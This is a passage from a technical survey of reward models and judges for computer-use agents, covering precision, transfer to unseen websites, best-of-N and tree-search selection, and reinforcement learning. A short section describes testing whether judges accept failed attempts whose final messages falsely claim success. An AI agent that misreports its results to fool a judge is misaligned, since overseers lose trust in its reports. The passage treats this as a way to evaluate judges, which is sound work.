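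Lù and colleagues tested a judge based on GPT-4o mini with and without a view of the page. Given the agent's text and the final screenshot, the judge had a precision of 64.5 percent and a recall of 78.3 percent. Without any view of the page, its precision was 60.7 percent and its recall 73.9 percent. The judge evidently based most of its verdicts on the text, though GPT-4o mini is an old and small model.

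The types of failure that judges miss support the same conclusion. On the hard subset, judges had more trouble with failures in which the agent misread the screen or clicked the wrong place than with planning failures, which are often visible in the text. The evidence as a whole supports the claim that judges use screenshots poorly and depend on text, part of which the agent controls. This is a weaker claim than the one Sun and colleagues make.

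More screenshots do not reliably improve the verdicts. Sun and colleagues found no trend when they varied the number, whereas the *VeriCUA* experiments showed some improvement on the hard subset. Wan and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They always included the decisive screenshot, and found that adding others from the same trajectory made the verdicts worse, while adding the same amount of meaningless image data did not. The difficulty therefore seems to be finding the right screenshot among similar ones.

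A developer can test a reward model for this weakness by taking attempts that people have judged to be failures, replacing each final message with a confident claim of success, and counting how many of the model's verdicts change. If the verdicts are based on the result, very few should change.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

The first section showed that precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of failures that the judge accepts. Then

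precision = r × s ÷ (r × s + f × (1 − s))

Here is a judge with 80 percent recall and a 10 percent false-positive rate, applied to 1,000 attempts by agents of different ability.

| Attempts that succeed | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 89% | 85.0% |
| A fifth | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 67% | 88.0% |
| One in twenty | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% | 89.5% |

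The judge's accuracy rises as its verdicts of success become less reliable. In the last row, most of the attempts it accepts are failures, and a rule that rejected every attempt would be 95 percent accurate.

In the *VeriCUA* experiments, the ordinary judge had lower precision on ScienceBoard than on OSWorld, almost entirely because the agent succeeded less often on ScienceBoard. The judge's precision was 68.2 percent on OSWorld and 42.9 percent on ScienceBoard, although its accuracy was nearly the same, at 73.4 and 71.6 percent. The published figures imply that about 44 percent of the OSWorld attempts succeeded, compared with 24 percent on ScienceBoard. If the agent had succeeded as often on ScienceBoard as on OSWorld, the judge's precision there would have been about 66 percent.

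About half the attempts in many test sets are successes, so precision is higher than it would be for a weak agent. ExeVRM's precision of 82.9 percent comes from such a set. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be about 55 percent for an agent that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts. A developer about to train a weak agent on a hard task can expect precision closer to 55 percent.

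Even this calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same for every agent. They may differ, because a stronger agent's failures tend to come closer to success and are probably harder to reject. It is therefore safest to test the reward model on attempts by the agent that the developer intends to train, and to report the false-positive rate and recall separately, along with the share of attempts that succeeded.

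### Which tested models learned from demonstrations

Almost none of this evidence concerns reward models that learned from successful demonstrations. The 27 judges in *OSReward* and the 12 in *AgentRewardBench* are general-purpose models given a prompt, as are the models behind the Universal Verifier and VeriCUA. The trained judges in these studies mostly learned from other judges.

- OS-Shepherd, the pair of reward models that Sun and colleagues trained, learned from trajectories on which several strong judges agreed, and imitated the written reasoning of those judges. Training raised the smaller model's accuracy on the hard subset from 39.4 to 60.2 percent, and some of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks.
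- SeekJudge-9B, by Wan and colleagues, learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On CUAStepBench it had an F1 of 74.2 percent, compared with 82.2 for a human expert.
- SE-WSM, one of the seven models in *CUARewardBench*, learned from GPT-4o's labels on 860 attempts at 43 browser tasks. It accepted only 20 percent of successes and was less accurate than the untrained model it came from.

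OS-Shepherd's training data includes human demonstrations from OpenCUA, the project behind AgentNet, but Sun and colleagues didn't assume that they were successful. The judges accepted only 69 percent of the Windows and macOS recordings and 78 percent of the Ubuntu recordings. Some of the rejections must be mistakes, since a judge may not recognize an unusual route or may lack the decisive screenshot, but these judges usually err on the side of acceptance. If even half of the rejections were right, anyone who treats every AgentNet recording as a success, as ExeVRM's developers did, would be training on many false positives.

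Sun and colleagues left specialized reward models out of their comparison because these models have their own input formats. ARMAP and ExeVRM, the two clearest examples of learning from successes and constructed failures, therefore have no results on any of these human-labeled sets. ExeVRM would be easier to test because it needs only the instruction and one screenshot per step. A researcher could run it on OSReward after removing the tasks that require a written answer, since ExeVRM's input doesn't include those answers.

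## Judging websites, applications and tasks absent from training

A reward model learned from demonstrations is most useful where no demonstrations exist, such as on a new shopping website. Papers often report results on "unseen" data, which can mean anything from another attempt at a familiar task to a new operating system. Whether a test measures performance on new software therefore depends on how the developer split the data into training and test sets.

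### What can be new about a test

*Mind2Web* (2023) offers three levels of novelty for tasks on real websites. The table adds three more that matter for reward models.

| What is new | Example for the shoe task | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Training covered shirts from the same store | Mind2Web's 252 "cross-task" tasks |
| Website | Training covered other shops | Its 177 "cross-website" tasks |
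| Kind of website | Training covered travel and entertainment sites, but no shops | Its 912 "cross-domain" tasks |
| Application or operating system | Training covered websites, but not the store's phone app | Leave out every recording from one application or platform |
| Length | Training covered five-step purchases, not a comparison of thirty shops | Leave out the longest attempts |
| Agent | Training covered people's purchases, not those of an agent that writes commands | Leave out every attempt by one agent |

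Changes of website, application and task are largely independent. For example, ARMAP's test on unseen ScienceWorld tasks changes the task but keeps the simulated world. Song and colleagues report separate ExeVRM scores for each platform, but these don't test new platforms because every platform was in the training data.

Changing the agent can affect how well a reward model works as much as changing the website. The reward model from SWE-Gym improved the coding agent it was built for but did not improve stronger ones.

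### How test tasks leak into training

If a developer shuffles many attempts at the same tasks before splitting them into training and test sets, most test attempts will be at tasks that also appear in the training set. This may have happened with ExeVRM's OSWorld attempts, in which case the model could have learned what each finished task looks like.

Leakage can also raise a reward model's measured accuracy when the model ignores the trajectory. Suppose the data covers ten tasks, and agents complete five of them in 90 percent of attempts and the other five in 10 percent. A model that has only memorized which tasks are easy will accept every attempt at those and reject every attempt at the others. It will be right 90 percent of the time on these ten tasks, but its accuracy on new tasks could be no better than chance.

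Splitting by task prevents this only if the tasks really differ. *AdaptAgent* (2024) reports that Mind2Web's cross-task test set overlaps substantially with its training set. To fix this, it compares all tasks on the same website by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of elements two sets share divided by the number in either set. If the elements are words, "add blue canvas shoe size 10 to cart" and the same request for size 9 have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78. For each site, it reserves the tasks least similar to their closest match for testing.

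A success and any failure constructed from it also belong on the same side of the split.

### AgentRM: one reward model for nine tasks

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on three text environments (WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld) and tested them on those three and six others. The training labels came from the environments' own outcome scores, so the experiment tests whether the models transfer to new tasks, but not whether they can be learned without a task checker. Demonstrations had a smaller role, with a quarter used to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that then explored the tasks described by the instructions in the rest.

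The study compares three ways to build the reward.

- **Explicit reward.** The agent explores each task as a tree of alternative actions. To value a situation, it completes the task several times from there and averages the final scores. A model with an added scoring layer then learns to predict these values by minimizing the squared error.
- **Implicit reward.** The agent makes 16 complete attempts per instruction. A language model learns to match each outcome with β log(π_θ/π_ref), where β is a scaling constant and the ratio compares the attempt's probability under the trained and original models. The same expression for one action gives its step reward.
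- **Model judge.** An untrained 8-billion-parameter model receives the attempts and picks one.

For the explicit reward, the search extends the branch with the highest

V(s) + c √(log N(parent) ÷ (1 + N(s)))

Here V(s) is the estimated value of situation s, N counts visits, and c sets how strongly the search favors rarely visited branches. Suppose the agent has wrongly chosen size 9 in WebShop. Three of four completions buy that size and score 0.75, and one corrects it and scores 1. The situation's value is the average, 0.81, so the model learns to score the mistake as reversible.

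A preliminary experiment compared training the policy on one task with training a reward model on that task to choose among five attempts. The table shows the change in points.

| Trained on | What was trained | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Policy | +3.6 | −34.3 | −44.4 |
| WebShop | Reward model | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| ALFWorld | Policy | −8.4 | +36.5 | −33.2 |
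| ALFWorld | Reward model | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| ScienceWorld | Policy | −42.7 | −35.1 | +20.9 |
| ScienceWorld | Reward model | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

On tasks outside its training, the policy lost 33 points on average, while using the reward model to choose among the agent's attempts added 4. Xia and colleagues suggest that a trained policy overfits to the action sequences it has seen. The comparison favors the reward model, however, because it only selects from attempts the agent already makes, and even a random choice would score about as well as an average attempt. A retrained policy can lose the ability to act in an environment altogether.

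The main experiment trained one reward model on all three tasks and used it with an agent that had no task-specific training.

| Task | In reward training | Agent alone | Untrained judge picks from five | Explicit reward picks from five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Yes | 57.8 | 55.6 | 62.4 |
| ALFWorld | Yes | 51.1 | 59.0 | 67.7 |
| ScienceWorld | Yes | 48.5 | 29.3 | 50.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | No | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
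| Jericho (text adventures) | No | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (planning games) | No | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Maze | No | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| ToolQuery (looking up data) | No | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| ToolOperation (to-do lists, spreadsheets) | No | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| Average, weighted by test size | | 52.7 | 52.1 | 61.5 |

On average, the explicit reward added 8.8 points, the implicit reward added 2.0, and the untrained judge subtracted 0.6. These results favor an added scoring layer over an implicit reward for transfer between agent tasks, but the two rewards also learned from different labels, which may explain part of the difference.

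The gain averaged 9.7 points across the six unseen tasks and 7.6 across the three training tasks, counting each task equally. Most of the gain on unseen tasks came from BabyAI, which resembles two of the training tasks, and Maze, where 20 of the 28 points were also gained with the untrained judge. On the other four unseen tasks, the gain averaged 2.9 points, and the score on one of them, PDDL, fell.

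The same reward model also helped other agents, although it was trained only on attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model. It raised the average score of the much larger LLaMA-3-70B by 12.6 points, from 62.4 to 74.9. The unweighted average gain was 19 points on the three tasks used in training and 8 on the six others. With Qwen2.5-14B, the overall average rose by 7.2 points, but the ToolQuery score dropped from 80.0 to 48.3. The reward model improved ToolQuery scores for most of the other agents, so neither the task nor the agent alone accounts for the drop, and only testing that agent on that task would have revealed it.

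### Web-Shepherd on unfamiliar sites

*Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) used a method closer to learning from demonstrations. People recorded 851 tasks on 50 websites, all from Mind2Web's training list. At each step, the demonstrated action was the good example. The bad examples were different actions that language models proposed, after rules filtered out those that might also be valid.

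The resulting step reward model writes a checklist of subgoals from the instruction. It then judges each proposed action against the checklist and computes

reward = (1/L) Σ [P(yes) + 0.5 × P(in progress)]

where L is the number of items, the sum runs over them, and each P is the probability the model gives that answer for the item. In the test, the model had to score the demonstrated action above four wrong ones. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter version did so, with a reference checklist and with its own. The task counts follow from the published percentages.

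| Test set | Tasks | Reference checklist | Own checklist | GPT-4o, reference checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 40 | 82.4% | 80.3% | 46.5% |
| New websites | 39 | 80.4% | 76.4% | 52.0% |
| New kinds of website | 121 | 85.9% | 76.7% | 51.3% |
| WebArena | 20 | 95.7% | 94.2% | 53.6% |

With a reference checklist, the model was as accurate on new kinds of website as on new tasks. When it had to write the checklist itself, its accuracy fell by 2 points on new tasks, 4 on new websites and 9 on new kinds of website. Working out what success requires on an unfamiliar site therefore seems harder than recognizing progress towards it. Checklists that assumed a feature the site lacked, such as a filter, were among the three most frequent errors that Kim and colleagues found.

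Only the tasks and sites in this test were new. Two of the three models that proposed the wrong test actions had also supplied wrong actions for training, so the reward model faced familiar kinds of mistake. Results on another benchmark were much worse. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists how often various models prefer the better of two actions in three environments absent from training. Random choice would score 50 percent.

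| Model | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no reward training | 70.0% | 78.3% | 69.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 68.2% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reward training | 76.2% | 80.8% | 73.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 68.3% | 55.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by Peng and colleagues | 84.6% | 88.3% | 79.7% |

Web-Shepherd started from models in the same two families, so its training appears to have made it worse at judging these environments. Part of the gap may come from the format, since Web-Shepherd scores actions one at a time while the other models compared two directly. Its scores also come from an earlier paper. Even so, Web-Shepherd picked the right one of five actions 96 percent of the time on one set of WebArena tasks but the better of two only 68 percent of the time on another, so it is too simple to say that it generalized to WebArena.

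The last row shows that reward training can transfer to these environments. Peng and colleagues drew on the same pool of demonstrations as Web-Shepherd but used a different method to choose the wrong action paired with each correct one. In WebArbiter, an earlier dataset built from those demonstrations, only 24 percent of pairs contrasted two actions of the same type on elements that both existed on the page. In many of the other pairs, the wrong action clicked a button that wasn't there, so a model could reject it without considering the instruction. Peng and colleagues raised the share to 75 percent by proposing wrong actions on other real elements, such as a nearby date in a calendar.

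Averaged over the three environments, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 74.2 percent when trained on WebArbiter and 80.7 percent when trained on the new data. A control with the same share of such pairs, but with wrong actions chosen from the current page alone, scored only 75.5 percent. The full method also used the routes that demonstrations took through each site. The share of realistic pairs is therefore not enough, and it matters which real element the wrong action targets. (In a manual check of 100 pairs from each dataset, the supposedly wrong action was actually valid in 30 WebArbiter pairs and 12 of the new ones.)

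### OS-Shepherd and the transfer of strictness

Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd, the pair of reward models from *OSReward*, on attempts at tasks in a far wider range of software. Model judges labeled these attempts, giving about 320,000 verdicts across the web, Windows, macOS, Ubuntu and Android. Sun and colleagues filtered the trajectories for agreement among the judges, keeping roughly 85 percent, and then trained the models in two stages.

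1. **Imitation.** The models trained on 96,600 samples of a judge's reasoning and verdict, covering about 70,000 trajectories.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The models practiced on about 3,100 trajectories, mostly failures that looked like successes. Sun and colleagues chose cases that the model got wrong in its default answer but right in some random samples. A correct verdict earned 1, a wrong verdict in the right format 0.1, and a badly formatted answer 0.

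The developers compared every training instruction with every OSReward instruction and found no pair above their similarity threshold. On the full benchmark, the second stage raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 76.7 to 86.1 percent. The model rejected 86.0 percent of failures, up from 59.9, but accepted 86.6 percent of successes, down from 98.9. This was mainly a trade of one kind of error for the other, and the model's overall ability to tell successes from failures stayed about the same.

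Sun and colleagues then compared the models' judgments with those of the checkers in OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, benchmarks whose tasks and trajectories were not in the training data. OS-Shepherd agreed with the checkers more often than any other open model on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and matched the leading commercial judges on WebArena. On all three benchmarks, it beat an open general model about 44 times the size of OS-Shepherd's smaller version.

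The model improved on these benchmarks, but its balanced accuracy was roughly unchanged. The improvement mostly reflects a stricter threshold that transferred from training. That is useful in a reward, but it isn't evidence that the model understands unfamiliar software better. Some of the software was also familiar, since the phone data came from a collection built around AndroidWorld's environment, so the phone test covered new tasks but probably not new applications.

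Long attempts remain difficult to judge. Half of OS-Shepherd's training trajectories had 12 steps or fewer and 90 percent had at most 25, while some attempts in OSReward run to 100 steps. A good average over mostly short attempts is weak evidence of good performance on long ones.

### Where the transfer comes from

One explanation is that success looks similar across tasks and applications. Competent agents rarely repeat themselves, and many applications confirm a completed action. AgentRM gives some support for this explanation. Using a reward model trained on shopping to choose among attempts at science experiments raised scores by 16.3 points, slightly more than using one trained on science experiments. The two tasks share almost no content, so the model must have learned something general, perhaps that good attempts are orderly. The general reward model also relied mainly on the agent's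 actions. Removing the agent's thoughts and the environment's responses lowered its average from 61.5 to 58.3, although the Maze score fell from 80 to 44.

General cues can mislead, though. If the task is to buy size 10, an agent that buys size 9 in five neat steps looks as orderly as one that buys the right size.

Pretrained knowledge explains much of a reward model's performance on new software. Before any reward training, language models have already learned from text about shops, spreadsheets and code repositories. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 80.9 percent on the three new environments without reward training and 86.3 percent with it, so the original model already achieved 31 of the 36 points above chance. In AgentRM, the untrained judge slightly outperformed the trained reward model on ToolQuery. Without the original model's score, a trained model's score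 on new software is therefore weak evidence of what it learned from the demonstrations.

Reward models also seem to depend on the layouts they trained on, though the evidence for this is weaker. When GPT-4o proposed five actions at each step and Web-Shepherd chose one, the agent's success rate rose from 31.5 to 39.4 percent on 165 WebArena tasks, but on GitLab it fell from 56.3 to 46.9 percent. The reward model that Peng and colleagues trained also lowered success on GitLab, to 41.2 percent. They suggest that code repositories look too different from the consumer websites in the demonstrations.

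But a prompted GPT-4o mini, which had no such training, also lowered GitLab success, to 40.6 percent. GPT-4o's first choice may be hard to improve on in GitLab tasks. There were also only about 32 GitLab tasks, so Web-Shepherd's decline amounts to three tasks. A better test would keep the tasks and change only the layout, for example by moving the cart or renaming its buttons, and count how many verdicts change.

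The training loss may also affect transfer. Kim and colleagues trained a version of Web-Shepherd on the same data with the pairwise loss, and it did worse, especially on WebArena. They found that this version made poor use of the checklist, the part of the input that describes what the new task requires.

### A good average and a misread cart

Suppose that in every shop in the training data, any product shown on the cart page is in the cart. A new shop has a "save for later" button and lists saved products lower on the same page. An agent asked to add a blue canvas shoe in size 10 to the cart selects the right shoe but clicks "save for later". The last page is headed "Your cart" and shows the right shoe, color, size and price, but the cart is empty. A reward model that learned to look for the product on the cart page will accept the attempt.

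Suppose a developer tests the model on 20 new shops with 50 attempts each. In 19 of them, it judges 855 of 950 attempts correctly, or 90 percent. In the shop with saved products, half the attempts succeed and half fail by saving the shoe for later, but the model accepts all 50. Its overall accuracy is 880 out of 1,000, or 88 percent. The developer would see good transfer, although the model's verdicts in one shop don't distinguish successes from failures.

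A convention can also make a reward model too strict on sites that don't follow it. If Web-Shepherd's checklist for buying the shoe has four items and one is "filter by size", a perfect purchase in a shop without a size filter may score at most 0.75. Every attempt in that shop would score low, so a cut-off chosen on other shops would reject successful ones.

### A split that separates the causes

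A developer can set up the test before training the reward model.

1. **Label the origin of each trajectory.** Record its task, website or application, agent and length. Relabeled and altered copies keep the labels of the original.
2. **Group what belongs together.** Put near-identical instructions in one group, and do the same with sites that run on the same store software, because their carts may be identical.
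3. **Set aside whole groups.** Reserve some sites for choosing cut-offs and model versions, and others for the final test. A site used for both is no longer new.
4. **Test on real attempts with human verdicts.** Constructed failures can share giveaways with the training data even when the site is new.
5. **Run two baselines.** The original model without reward training shows how much it already knew. A model that receives only the instruction shows whether some tasks are predictable without the trajectory.

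The test sets should change one thing at a time. All of them use new tasks.

| Test set | Websites | Agent | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Known | Known | Usual |
| New sites | New | Known | Usual |
| New agent | Known | New | Usual |
| Long tasks | Known | Known | Long |
| Everything new | New | New | Long |

If the false-positive rate is 8 percent on the reference set and 20 percent on new sites, the new sites probably caused the increase, provided the tasks are about equally hard. The last set shows whether the problems compound, as they did for AgentRM with Qwen on ToolQuery. The same design can test new applications or operating systems instead of websites.

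Results for each site matter as much as the average, and adding sites is more useful than adding attempts per site. If one shop in twenty lists saved products on its cart page, a random sample of 20 shops has a 36 percent chance of including none of them. With 60 shops, the chance is 5 percent. A developer who can afford 600 human judgments will therefore find more unfamiliar conventions with ten attempts in each of 60 shops than with thirty in each of 20.

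## Choosing among several attempts with the learned reward

Best-of-N selection and tree search leave the agent's weights unchanged, so they work even with commercial models that a developer can't retrain. But the agent must be able to repeat the task safely, and the reward model's errors limit the success rate no matter how many attempts the agent makes.

### Best-of-N and tree search

In best-of-N, every attempt runs independently to the end, even if it goes wrong at the second step. Tree search can instead go back and try a different action. Chen and colleagues used a version called Monte Carlo tree search in ARMAP.

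1. On each page, the agent suggests up to ten actions, and the search tries one of them.
2. When the attempt ends, the reward model scores the whole trajectory.
3. Each action keeps the highest score of any attempt that included it.
4. The next attempt favors actions that have a high score or that the search has rarely tried.

If buying size 9 gets a low score, the search can return to the product page and choose size 10.

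### When an agent can try again

Both methods need every attempt to start from the same state. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, note that virtual machines make this practical because developers can save and copy their state. But attempts can still interfere with each other through email, cloud storage or shopping carts. If the first attempt leaves a size 9 shoe in a real cart and the second adds a size 10, the cart holds both. If the agent completes the purchase in each of ten attempts, it places ten orders before the reward model chooses an attempt.

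Tree search also has to undo actions. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) does this by resetting the website and repeating the earlier steps, which fails if an action has permanently changed something. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) therefore flags most button clicks as potentially destructive and explores safer options first. After each action, it checks the browser's network traffic for requests that usually change data on the server. If it finds one, it discards all earlier pages and continues the search from the current page.

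Choosing among several attempts suits shopping, since an agent can compare products freely and buy only once. But the choice has to come before the purchase, so the reward model must score attempts that lack their final step.

Choudhury avoids having to undo actions by choosing at every step. The agent proposes N actions, a step reward model scores them, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring one. It follows a single sequence of actions, so it may miss an easier one.

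Repeated attempts also cost money. In the desktop experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, one attempt by an agent based on GPT-5 cost 72 cents and took 15 minutes on average. Ten attempts therefore cost about $7 per task, and comparing all ten at the end cost 3 cents.

### What ARMAP gained

Chen and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts per task on WebShop and ScienceWorld, and up to 100 on Game of 24. On WebShop, an agent based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an average match score of 52.0 with one randomly sampled attempt, 62.0 with best-of-N and 66.8 with tree search. Success rates may have risen by a different amount. Best-of-N and tree search used reward models from different points in training, which may explain part of the gap between them.

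The table gives the average over the three environments. "Greedy" means that the agent always takes the action it considers most probable.

| Agent | One sampled attempt | One greedy attempt | Best-of-N | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 38.0 | 37.5 | 46.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 27.0 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 12.2 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
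| Phi, 3.8 billion | 15.2 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker agents gain more because they produce more bad attempts for the reward model to reject. Compared with one sampled attempt, tree search added 17.4 points for Mistral, 14.8 for Phi and 11.3 for the largest agent, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama doesn't fit the pattern, with a gain of only 5.6. The pattern also mostly disappears when the baseline is a greedy attempt, where the gains were 10.1 points for Mistral, 12.5 for Phi and 11.8 for the largest agent. Random sampling lowers Mistral's score a lot, which makes its gain over a sampled attempt look larger.

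The gains were uneven on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. The largest agent scored 55.1 with a greedy attempt, 57.0 with best-of-N and 55.9 with tree search. Phi scored 6.5 with a greedy attempt, 17.0 with best-of-N and 24.3 with tree search.

The search method mattered more than the source of the reward in the first section's comparison with imitation and a prompted judge, where Phi was the agent. Switching from best-of-N to tree search added 8.3 points with the learned reward and 10.5 with the prompted judge. Replacing the prompted judge with the learned reward added 4.0 points with best-of-N and 1.8 with tree search.

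Because the agent's weights stay fixed, a developer can also change the goal without retraining anything. When Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for price from the learned reward, the average price of the products that tree search chose on WebShop fell from $97.90 to $69.00, and the match score fell from 66.8 to 62.4.

### When the chosen attempt is worse than average

Choosing among attempts with a poor reward model can give worse results than choosing at random. The table shows how well the largest agent did on ScienceWorld with different reward models choosing among its attempts.

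| How the attempt was chosen | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled attempt | 53.9 | 50.6 |
| One greedy attempt | 57.2 | 55.1 |
| Standard reward model, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| Larger model from the same family, 13 billion | 61.2 | 60.7 |
| Model from an older family, 13 billion | 44.3 | 48.2 |
| Standard model, a fifth of the training data | 52.1 | 50.0 |
| Standard model, trained to classify single trajectories | 47.2 | 43.3 |

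The last three reward models chose attempts that were worse on average than a single sampled one. Chen and colleagues report that performance doesn't fall dramatically with less data, which holds for the weaker agents, but the benefit disappeared for this agent.

The last row also shows that the pairwise training loss, which only ranks attempts at the same task, did better than classification for all four agents.

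The paper's appendix gives examples of wrong choices. In one WebShop task, the reward model's scores accounted for price and size but not for a fluoride requirement, which appeared only in the product description. In another, no attempt got both the color and the size of a blackout shade right, and the reward model favored color. WebShop's formula weights the two equally, so the choice wouldn't lower the benchmark score, but a shade in the wrong size is useless to the buyer. Chen and colleagues suggest training on more instructions with detailed conditions and using a general language model to correct the scores.

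### Selection with InversePRM

Choudhury tested step-by-step selection with InversePRM, which learns from demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. Selecting actions with the first reward model raised the initial policy's success rate on ALFWorld from 64.9 to 69.0 percent. The policy trained with that reward model reached 88.0 percent when its actions were also selected with that model.

Choudhury correctly concludes that the quality of the policy matters more than the number of candidates. The improved policy succeeded in 82.8 percent of games without selection, so most of the improvement came from training. Selection added 4.1 percentage points to the initial policy's success rate and 5.2 to the improved policy's, or about six and seven of the 134 test games. The success rate leveled off after the second round of training.

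### Why more attempts stop helping

The yes-or-no judge from the earlier precision example has 80 percent recall and a 10 percent false-positive rate. If an agent succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts, the judge accepts 16 successes and 8 failures out of every 100 attempts, a precision of 67 percent. More attempts make it more likely that the judge accepts at least one, but they don't change this precision if the developer submits one of the accepted attempts at random.

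Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for N attempts:

success rate = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the share of attempts that the reward model accepts and that succeed, and s is the share it accepts in total. In the example, a is 0.16 and s is 0.24. With eight attempts, the reward model accepts at least one 89 percent of the time, which gives a success rate of 59 percent. If the developer submits a random attempt when the reward model rejects all eight, the rate is about 60 percent. A perfect judge would reach 83 percent, the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds.

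Reducing false positives helps more than adding attempts. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, eight attempts give a success rate of about 67 percent, the same as unlimited attempts with a false-positive rate of 10 percent.

The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent succeeds in 40 percent of attempts on half the tasks and never on the others. The average is still 20 percent, but every attempt that the reward model accepts on an impossible task is wrong. With unlimited attempts, the success rate approaches 84 percent on the easier tasks and 0 on the others, so the overall limit falls from 67 to 42 percent.

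On the impossible tasks, extra attempts do harm because they raise the chance that the reward model accepts at least one failure, from 10 percent with one attempt to 57 percent with eight. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports simulations with a penalty for wrong answers. The agent solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and the remaining hard ones produce more false positives, so the benefit of further attempts soon shrinks and can become negative. If the penalty is large enough, it is best not to attempt the task, which could apply to an agent that buys things.

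Experiments with reward models show a similar plateau. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, the share of problems with at least one correct solution approached 100 percent, but selection with a reward model stopped improving before 100 samples.

### What a continuous score changes

If the reward model gives a continuous score, it can select the highest-scoring attempt among those it would accept. Iyengar proves that the success rate then approaches the precision among the highest-scoring attempts, which can be higher or lower than the average precision.

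Two reward models can accept the same 16 successes and 8 failures in every 100 attempts but rank them differently. For example, one might give its highest scores to 8 successes and 1 failure, and the other to 2 successes and 4 failures, perhaps because those failures look unusually tidy. The table shows the resulting success rates, with ties broken at random.

| Attempts | Yes-or-no reward | Top scores mostly correct | Top scores mostly wrong |
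|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 60% | 67% | 52% |
| 32 | 67% | 87% | 39% |
| No limit | 67% | 89% | 33% |

With the second reward model, the success rate peaks at about ten attempts and then falls. *SWE-RM* reports a similar decline in its experiments with little training data.

A scorer that helps on one kind of task can fail on another. Iyengar reports that choosing the answer scored highest by one combination of judges and reward models was correct 86 to 93 percent of the time on a mathematics test, compared with about 81 percent for selection with yes-or-no judges. On graduate-level science questions, the same method was correct about 43 percent of the time, below the 46 to 49 percent from a single judge's verdicts.

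Finer scores avoid ties, but the judge can still prefer a wrong attempt. Kwok and colleagues asked a judge 100 times to score two attempts at speeding up a database query, only one of which was correct. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the judge gave both attempts the same score 88 times and ranked the correct one first 12 times. With averaged scores on a finer scale, it never tied, ranking the correct attempt first 77 times and the wrong one first 23 times. When their system chose among five attempts on Terminal-Bench, the success rate rose from 83.1 to 86.5 percent. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1 percent.

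Comparing attempts directly may work better than scoring each one separately. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested both approaches on OSWorld, using ten attempts per task by an agent based on GPT-5 Mini. The agent succeeded 49.8 percent of the time on average. Selecting attempts with a prompted judge that scored each one from 1 to 5 raised this only to 50.4 percent, while a judge that compared summaries of all ten raised it to 60.2 percent. The second judge also had better descriptions of what each action changed, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

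A developer can use a small set of the agent's own attempts, labeled for success, to choose a selection rule. On software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that rejecting every patch with a score below 0.5 lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the agent had no second attempt to submit instead. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch did better than any fixed cut-off.

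## Training an agent by reinforcement learning on the learned reward

Choosing among attempts requires extra attempts on every task. Reinforcement learning instead uses the scores to change the agent's weights so that a single attempt succeeds more often.

### One round of training

Most of the agents in this section train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task, as described in the first section. Each round has four steps.

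1. The agent makes a group of attempts at each of several tasks. It samples its actions at random from the policy, so the attempts differ.
2. The reward model scores each attempt.
3. The method normalizes the scores within the group. The result is each attempt's advantage.
4. An update makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

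The update limits how far the policy can move in one round. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, write the contribution of one action as

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the advantage, ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose the agent chose size 10 with probability 0.50 in a successful attempt. With ε = 0.2, raising that probability above 0.60 brings no further benefit in this round. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the original model. The loss covers only the text the agent wrote, while instructions and screenshots serve as context. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) uses them the same way in training a much larger agent on rewards from checkers.

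In the SeekJudge experiments, Wan and colleagues trained the agent for 75 rounds, with eight tasks per round and eight attempts per task. Training took about a day on eight A100 processors.

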